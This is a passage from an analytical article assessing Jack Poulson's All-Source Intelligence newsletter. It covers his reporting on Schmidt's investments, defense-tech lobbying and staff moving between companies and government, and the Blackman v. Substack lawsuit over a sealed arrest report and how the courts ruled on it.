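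### Schmidt's investments

Poulson's article on the packet also pointed out, correctly, that Schmidt had invested in Anthropic. Anthropic named him as an investor when it announced a $124 million funding round in 2021, led by the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. The announcement does not give the size of his investment. Readers of the workshop's findings would want to know that the chair of the think tank that brought Anthropic together with the CIA had invested in the company two years earlier.

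In the same article, Poulson wrote that Schmidt had invested in a firm "designed to directly profit from a hot war with China" by controlling supply chain chokepoints. He was referring to America's Frontier Fund, and to a recording he had made public some months before starting the newsletter. The original report is The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great* (2023). On February 1, 2023, Poulson attended a technology finance event at Silicon Valley Bank's Manhattan offices, where a man who gave his name only as "Tom" stood in for the fund's president. After a panel discussion, Tom told a group of attendees that if "the China-Taiwan situation happens", some of the fund's investments "will 10x, like overnight". He gave the example of a component with a total market of $200 million on which a $50 billion market depended. If only China made it, a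 war would multiply its value.

The fund did not respond to The Intercept. The recording is good evidence that someone speaking for the fund saw war as a source of profit, but it does not show that anyone designed the fund for that purpose. The fund's website listed its aims as "once-in-a-generation returns" and the economic competitiveness of the United States and its allies. An investor who backs a second supplier of a part that only China makes will profit from a war and also ease the shortage, so the same investment is consistent with both the recording and the website.

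It is also unclear whether "invested" accurately describes Schmidt's role. The Intercept wrote that the fund began with support from him and Palantir cofounder Peter Thiel, but did not describe the terms. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* gives Schmidt a larger role, saying he was quietly building the fund.

The Intercept found a more concrete conflict of interest than the one in Poulson's sentence. While Gilman Louie was the fund's chief executive, he also sat on President Biden's Intelligence Advisory Board and a State Department advisory board, and the fund could gain from a crisis those boards might discuss. He had earlier run In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, and served with Schmidt on the AI commission.

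### Lobbying and the AI+ Expo

The newsletter has published little about registered lobbying, which companies must disclose to Congress, and does not appear to have devoted an article to lobbying by Palantir, Anduril, Scale AI or Shield AI. Responsible Statecraft reported that Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI had increased their lobbying. It also reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired three lobbying firms after Donald Trump won the 2024 election.

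Poulson writes more about how companies pitch to officials in person. In *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, he used leaked material to show that Scale AI had promoted itself as an "ammo factory" for the "AI wars", and that the military had heard pitches for OpenAI's tools months earlier than the press had reported.

SCSP's AI+ Expo, a free three-day event in Washington in June 2025, brought many of these companies together with officials who might buy from them. Goldman, covering it for Fortune, called the "soft lobbying" there omnipresent. Tesla gave self-driving demonstrations while its chief executive, Elon Musk, was pressing lawmakers on the rules for autonomous vehicles. In his keynote, Schmidt described an army built around drones and said he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to the companies that make them, many of which were exhibiting. SCSP's chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari,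 told Goldman that industry, universities and government need somewhere to meet because Washington makes technology policy but isn't a technology city.

Poulson focused on the protests and the organizers' response. *Code Pink disrupts former Google CEO's interview at his DC AI expo* describes activists from the antiwar group Code Pink interrupting Schmidt's talk to protest the war in Gaza. They also disrupted talks by former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Mike Gallagher, Palantir's head of defense.

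Poulson reports in *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions* that on the second day, Palantir had Jessica Le Masurier of France 24 removed after she pressed its staff on camera about a $30 million immigration enforcement contract. Poulson and Max Blumenthal, who runs the news site The Grayzone, filmed this, and Palantir's staff had security guards remove them too. The organizers let both men back in after they promised to film only with permission. About an hour later, the organizers ejected Blumenthal permanently after he questioned a former Israeli military intelligence chief. SCSP told the journalists that filming without explicit permission broke the event's rules. The next day, guards searched Poulson's bag, and one laughed and confirmed that they were looking for flags.

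Poulson was a party to these events, and Le Masurier shared a byline with him a month later, so outside evidence matters. *Palantir removes journalists watching demonstration* (Roush, 2025) summarizes a report by Caroline Haskins of WIRED, whom a Palantir employee had threatened with the police for watching software demonstrations at the company's booth. Her report is an independent, first-hand account of similar treatment. WIRED relied on Poulson for the other three removals, but Eliano Younes, the Palantir executive involved, later publicly defended the ejections and blamed the journalists, according to Techdirt's *Palantir Continues To Burnish Its Evil Tech Overlord Reputation By Kicking Journalists*. The removals clearly happened. "Google-affiliated" in Poulson's headline overstates the connection, because the expo belonged to Schmidt's think tank and Google's visible role was a booth.

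Also at the expo, Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, raised a good objection to Poulson's way of reading contracts. When Montgomery claimed that the United States had disarmed itself in information warfare, Poulson cited a contract worth up to $500 million between special operations forces and General Dynamics. Montgomery accepted that the contract existed but doubted that it had yielded even $5 million worth of product. Neither man could prove his point from the contract's ceiling alone.

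### Moves between companies and government

In March 2024, Poulson reported in *Brief* that Radha Iyengar Plumb, whom his headline called a "former Google Trust & Safety exec", would become the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer. Breaking Defense had published the news earlier that day. Poulson's short item is one of the newsletter's most popular posts.

The Department of Defense's official biography confirms that Plumb worked at Google and lists two Pentagon posts she held between that job and the AI office: chief of staff to the deputy secretary of defense, then second-ranking official for acquisition and sustainment. Poulson mentioned only the acquisition post. By his account, Plumb spent only about a year at Google, starting in February 2020, so roughly three years separated that job from the AI office. Before working in Silicon Valley, she had worked at the RAND Corporation, the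 White House, the Energy Department and the Pentagon. A headline calling her a Pentagon veteran who had briefly worked at Google would have been at least as accurate.

Poulson suggested that Plumb's work at Google and her earlier work on special operations overlapped in "information warfare", but he gave no example of her work in that field. A career history can show whom a person is likely to know and which employers they might sympathize with, but to show influence a reporter would need a particular decision, evidence of the person's part in it, and some benefit to the former employer. The newsletter has not reported any such decision by Plumb. Her office signed its agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2025, after the administration that appointed her had ended.

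The same article gives stronger examples of people moving the other way, from government to Google. Google Public Sector, the division that sells to government, had a board that included a former head of US Special Operations Command, a former Air Force chief of staff and a former head of the CIA's science and technology directorate. Poulson understood the division to be handling Google's cloud contracts with the CIA and the Pentagon. These directors had helped run the organizations Google was selling to, a much closer connection than Plumb's year in Trust & Safety. Their past roles do not show that any of them helped win a contract.

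OpenAI rewrote its rules to allow work with the Defense Department and then recruited Paul Nakasone to its board in 2024, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Cyber Command, which Nakasone once led, later bought training from the company. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had addressed any real or perceived conflict of interest, and it did not respond. The question was fair, but the only evidence of a conflict is the order of events. Nakasone no longer ran the command when it signed the contract, which followed a competition.

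Poulson heard Steven Sloss, Anthropic's product manager for the US government, speak on a panel in January 2025. According to *The next year of AI target analysis*, Sloss wondered whether AI could combine commercial satellite images to track a tank "from factory to field", instead of glimpsing it three times a year. Sloss had joined Anthropic in October 2024, a month before it announced the Palantir deal.

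In a later summary, published in March 2026, Poulson described Sloss as a "former Palantir employee" whom Anthropic had hired to pitch to intelligence agencies, "including for military targeting". Sloss had spent about five and a half years at Palantir, but Poulson's own earlier article shows that he came to Anthropic from Microsoft, where he had worked for roughly four years. The remark about the tank was hypothetical, though it is hard to see why anyone would follow a tank that closely except to be able to strike it. Poulson's reading has since gained support. According to The American Conservative, by spring 2026 military planners were using Claude inside Palantir's Maven system to draw up prioritized lists of targets in Iran.

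People who defend such moves argue that the government cannot buy or use AI well without staff who understand it. Intelligence professionals at the Special Competitive Studies Project's workshops admitted that their agencies lacked people with deep knowledge of AI and that industries such as finance and insurance were much better at recruiting them. The project therefore recommended hiring more highly trained people and retraining existing staff. The shortage is real, and it justifies appointments like that of Plumb's predecessor, Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. It is a weaker justification for appointing Plumb, an economist who worked mainly on policy and research. It does not justify retired generals and intelligence chiefs joining the boards of companies that sell to their old agencies.

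## The Premise Data lawsuit and the newsletter's reception

The best-documented response to All-Source Intelligence is a lawsuit by Maury Blackman, the former chief executive of the data company Premise Data. In October 2024, Blackman sued Poulson for $25 million over articles about his own arrest almost three years earlier. A San Francisco judge dismissed the suit in February 2025, and a California appeals court upheld the dismissal in September 2026.

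Premise pays gig workers around the world to collect information through a phone app. Poulson wrote about its military customers before he wrote about the arrest, and his lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, summarized that reporting for the appeals court. Greene and Noble (2025) wrote in *Brief of Defendant and Respondent Jack Poulson* that Premise had received tens of millions of dollars for Defense Department work and that under Blackman it ran covert intelligence operations for US special operations forces, including in Afghanistan. This is one side's brief, but it draws on The Wall Street Journal's reporting as well as Poulson's. Poulson also reported that Blackman had confirmed in a public court filing that the company worked for defense and intelligence agencies. The brief's most serious claim, that Russia used Premise's platform to target airstrikes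 on Ukraine, is only an allegation.

### The sealed arrest report

San Francisco police arrested Blackman in December 2021 on suspicion of felony domestic violence. Prosecutors did not pursue charges, and in February 2022 a judge sealed the arrest under a California law for people whose arrests did not end in a conviction. Under the law, a sealed arrest is "deemed not to have occurred". Anyone who spreads information about it risks a civil penalty of $500 to $2,500, which only a public prosecutor can seek.

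The police were slow to carry out the order. In May 2022, after the judge had issued it, the department released the arrest report to a lawyer through its public records portal. A police document that Greene and Noble gave the appeals court indicates that the department's records unit received the order in October 2022 and sealed the files that December.

In early September 2023, a confidential source sent Poulson a copy of the report over the messaging app Signal. The copy had no stamp marking it as sealed. Poulson said he then phoned the records unit, which confirmed the details he planned to use and did not mention a sealing order. He published an article and a copy of the report on September 14.

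In *Appellant's Reply Brief*, Blackman's lawyers questioned the phone call, pointing out that Poulson had not given its date or the name of the person he spoke to, and that in October 2023 the police refused seven requests for information about the report (Marek and Sanghvi, 2026). Those are fair reasons to want more detail, but the October refusals do not show what a clerk said on the phone in September.

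By November 2023, Blackman had told Poulson about the sealing order. Poulson left the report online and, according to Marek and Sanghvi, linked to it in five more posts through June 2024. Blackman lost his job at Premise in December 2023, and Poulson reported that the arrest was part of the reason.

In September 2024, Blackman's lawyer David Marek demanded that Poulson take everything down. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office then sent letters to Substack and Poulson. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *City attorney tells journalist to unpublish articles about arrest report* quotes the office's demand to "immediately remove the Incident Report and its contents" from Substack. The city's letter to Poulson is dated October 3, the day Blackman sued. The city never went to court to seek penalties.

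### The lawsuit and the trial judge's reasoning

Blackman sued Poulson, Tech Inquiry, Substack and Amazon Web Services, which provides cloud hosting. His 15 claims included invasion of privacy, defamation and interference with his business relationships. He also wanted an order removing every webpage that mentioned the arrest report.

Blackman sued as an anonymous "Doe". In December 2024 a judge refused to let him stay anonymous, partly because the details of the arrest were already public. Two weeks later Blackman acknowledged the arrest in an unsealed declaration. In January 2025 the same judge issued two orders that are hard to reconcile. One placed a lightly redacted copy of the report in the court's public file, and the other sealed every copy the parties had filed.

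The suit brought the arrest far more attention than the newsletter had. Marek and Sanghvi told the appeals court that no news organization had picked up Poulson's article, and argued that this proved it was not news. By early 2025 the San Francisco Chronicle was covering the lawsuit. The title of Gazetteer SF's *Judge tosses SF lawsuit that spurred Streisand Effect for tech exec’s arrest* refers to the way an attempt to hide something can end up publicizing it.

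The defendants responded with anti-SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) motions, which ask a court to dismiss a lawsuit early if it targets protected speech. In California, the defendant must first show that the suit arises from speech on a public issue, and the plaintiff must then show that the claims have at least minimal merit. Judge Christine Van Aken heard the motions on February 4, 2025, and granted them in a written order ten days later. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over Journalist's Publication of Information About Sealed Arrest* (2025) reproduces much of her tentative ruling, which she largely adopted.

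Van Aken found that the articles concerned a public issue. California courts had held that the public has an interest in the character of business leaders who present themselves as trustworthy. She saw no reason why the character of the head of a company with government contracts and a security clearance should matter less.

Blackman's side answered that he was not a public figure, and his lawyer said at the hearing that Blackman was no Zuckerberg. Marek and Sanghvi later added that an arrest without a conviction can cast doubt on someone's integrity only if the reader assumes guilt. This is a serious objection to the article as journalism. The arrest is not evidence of what Premise did for the military. The best reason to report it is Blackman's security clearance, because the government considers personal conduct when it grants clearances. But Poulson did not ask US Special Operations Command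 whether the arrest affected Blackman's clearance until November 2023, two months after the first article.

Blackman also argued that the anti-SLAPP law did not protect the publication because it was illegal. Van Aken agreed that the defendants had violated the sealing law by spreading the report, but the violation carried only civil penalties, and she read the California Supreme Court's exception for illegal speech as covering only crimes. She found that the criminal statutes Blackman cited did not apply. One concerned the state's summaries of a person's criminal history, not police reports of a single incident, and it exempted journalists. Another punished willful disobedience of a court order, but the text of the sealing order did not require Poulson to do anything.

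On the merits, Van Aken relied on a 2019 case about the singer Jenni Rivera. Rivera's former manager had broken a nondisclosure agreement to help make a television series, and the broadcaster Univision learned of the agreement only after licensing the show. That court let the claims against the manager and the producers proceed but held that the First Amendment protected Univision. Van Aken found Poulson's position similar because there was no evidence that he knew of the sealing order when he first published. She described the defendants' conduct after they learned of the order as "not taking down" the information.

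That description is too mild if Poulson linked to the report in five later posts. Marek and Sanghvi made this one of their main arguments on appeal, and it is better than their argument that a jury should decide whether he knew about the order from the start.

Blackman argued that the articles were false because a sealed arrest legally never happened. Van Aken replied that the law spares a person some of the consequences of an arrest but "cannot alter how past events unfolded". Blackman also argued that Poulson had implied that he witnessed the events and that Blackman was guilty. Van Aken held that a journalist is not liable for omitting details the subject wanted included. Greene and Noble said that Poulson never reported or implied that Blackman had been charged or convicted.

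Van Aken also dismissed the claims against the companies and Tech Inquiry. She found that they had the same First Amendment protection, and Section 230, a federal law, shields online services from liability for what other people post.

### The appeal and the challenge to the sealing law

Blackman filed his notice of appeal on April 11, 2025, according to the list of court papers in EFF's *Blackman v. Substack, et al*. Amazon was not a party to the appeal. The two sides disagreed mainly over *The Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, a 1989 US Supreme Court case. A Florida newspaper had printed a rape victim's name from a police report that the sheriff's department had released by mistake, and the court ruled that the state could not punish the newspaper. Under the ruling, the government may punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance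 only to serve an interest "of the highest order".

Marek and Sanghvi argued that this rule did not protect Poulson. The press must obey laws that apply to everyone, they said, including California's sealing law. They added that the report was no longer legally public when Poulson received it, and that he got it from an anonymous source, not from the police. They also argued that sparing people the stigma of an arrest that led to no conviction is an interest of the highest order. Greene and Noble answered that Poulson had received the report lawfully and that the First Amendment protects truthful reporting on matters of public concern, even when it draws on confidential government records.

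The California Court of Appeal sided with Poulson on September 29, 2026, in *Blackman v. Substack*. The opinion begins with the *Florida Star* rule and describes the case as a conflict between privacy and press freedom. The judges noted that the police had released the report to a third party without restriction before an anonymous source sent it to Poulson. This makes the case similar to *Florida Star*, although here at least one more person handled the report. The rule also helps explain why Blackman's case failed despite the five later posts. Because the protection depends on how a publisher obtained the information, learning about a sealing order afterward does not by itself end it.

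The court certified the opinion for publication, which makes it binding on trial courts across California. *California court protects journalist’s reporting on sealed arrest record in Substack case* (Gougherty, 2026) reports that the judges also counted the newsletter as a news publication under state laws that exempt journalists from some limits on receiving criminal records, which matters to others who publish independently on services like Substack. The court also found that Section 230 protected Substack and Tech Inquiry, and it upheld an award of attorney fees to the defendants. *A CEO tried to bully a journalist into silence. He failed* (Substack, 2026) reports that the company expects to recover $240,000 in legal fees.

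Gougherty described the limits of the victory. Blackman's records are still sealed, and the court did not strike down the sealing law. The court based its decision on how the police had released the report and on the fact that Poulson had obtained it lawfully, so a reporter who stole a sealed report could not count on the same result.

The California press freedom group First Amendment Coalition and the law professor Eugene Volokh challenged the law directly in a separate federal lawsuit against San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, and the state's attorney general. They wanted to write about Blackman's efforts to suppress the report. In December 2024, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked officials from using the law against the publication of publicly available arrest information.

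The parties settled in June 2026. According to the First Amendment Coalition, state and city officials "did not even try to defend" the California law. Van Aken had avoided deciding whether it was constitutional. After two lawsuits, no final ruling has struck the law down and it remains on the books. The coalition wants the legislature to repeal it.

### Support for publication and opinions of the work

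Many of Poulson's supporters in these cases were defending his right to publish, not the accuracy of his work. The coalition and Volokh filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the appeal, and Volokh's own blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), published excerpts from it. They explained that they too had legally obtained the arrest report and wanted to discuss it. Their argument did not depend on whether Poulson's other articles were accurate.

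Some of the praise also came from people with a stake in the outcome. Noble (2026), one of Poulson's lawyers, called such suits "an attack on free speech" in *Victory! California Appeals Court Refuses to Revive Surveillance Tech CEO’s Meritless Lawsuit*. Substack was a defendant. The journalist Lee Fang, who defended Poulson in *Venture Capitalist Invokes Trans Dead-Naming to Justify Media Censorship*, has shared bylines with him in the newsletter.

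Van Aken also did not endorse Poulson's reporting on Premise. When she summarized the earlier posts about the company's military contracts, she attributed the claims with the phrase "according to those posts". She had to determine whether Poulson was writing about a matter of public interest, which did not require deciding whether his account of the contracts was accurate.

There are fewer opinions of the work itself. Matt Taibbi's Racket News interview with Poulson appeared in the same month as the first article on Blackman. Its title called Poulson a "real" open-source watchdog, in contrast to Bellingcat, a better-known group that investigates with public data. The interview is a clear endorsement, but it is mostly Poulson's own account of his career and methods, so it adds little evidence that his findings are correct.

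The 2025 Gaza investigation with France 24 is a stronger sign of professional trust than being quoted, because a broadcaster that publishes a joint investigation puts its own reputation behind the findings. But the investigation covered an aid operation and its security contractors, so it is weak evidence of trust in the newsletter's articles on military AI.

The newsletter had just over 3,000 subscribers when Blackman sued, so its reach depends heavily on other outlets, which have used its reporting with varying care. Biometric Update credited Poulson's finding about the Clearview AI reseller but covered the contract independently, while The American Conservative simply repeated his weak claim about Anthropic and the CIA.

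In 2022, before he started the newsletter, Poulson and Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept that Anomaly Six, a seller of phone-location data, had demonstrated its product by tracking phones at the headquarters of the CIA and the National Security Agency. Poulson has said that China's Ministry of State Security later cited the investigation. If the ministry did, the citation would show that a rival intelligence service found the story useful, but not that it had checked the story.

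The people and organizations that Poulson has written about have tended to dispute his conclusions more than his documents. Todd Huffman disputed the Khashoggi connection, and UNI Global Union disputed Poulson's account of why it dropped the cloud computing report. Blackman acknowledged his arrest but fought over whether Poulson could report it and what readers would infer from it. Poulson's accusation against OCCRP's publisher, a fellow journalist, over sensitive donors is much harder to prove than the existence of a contract, because it also depends on how one interprets the publisher's advice and motives.
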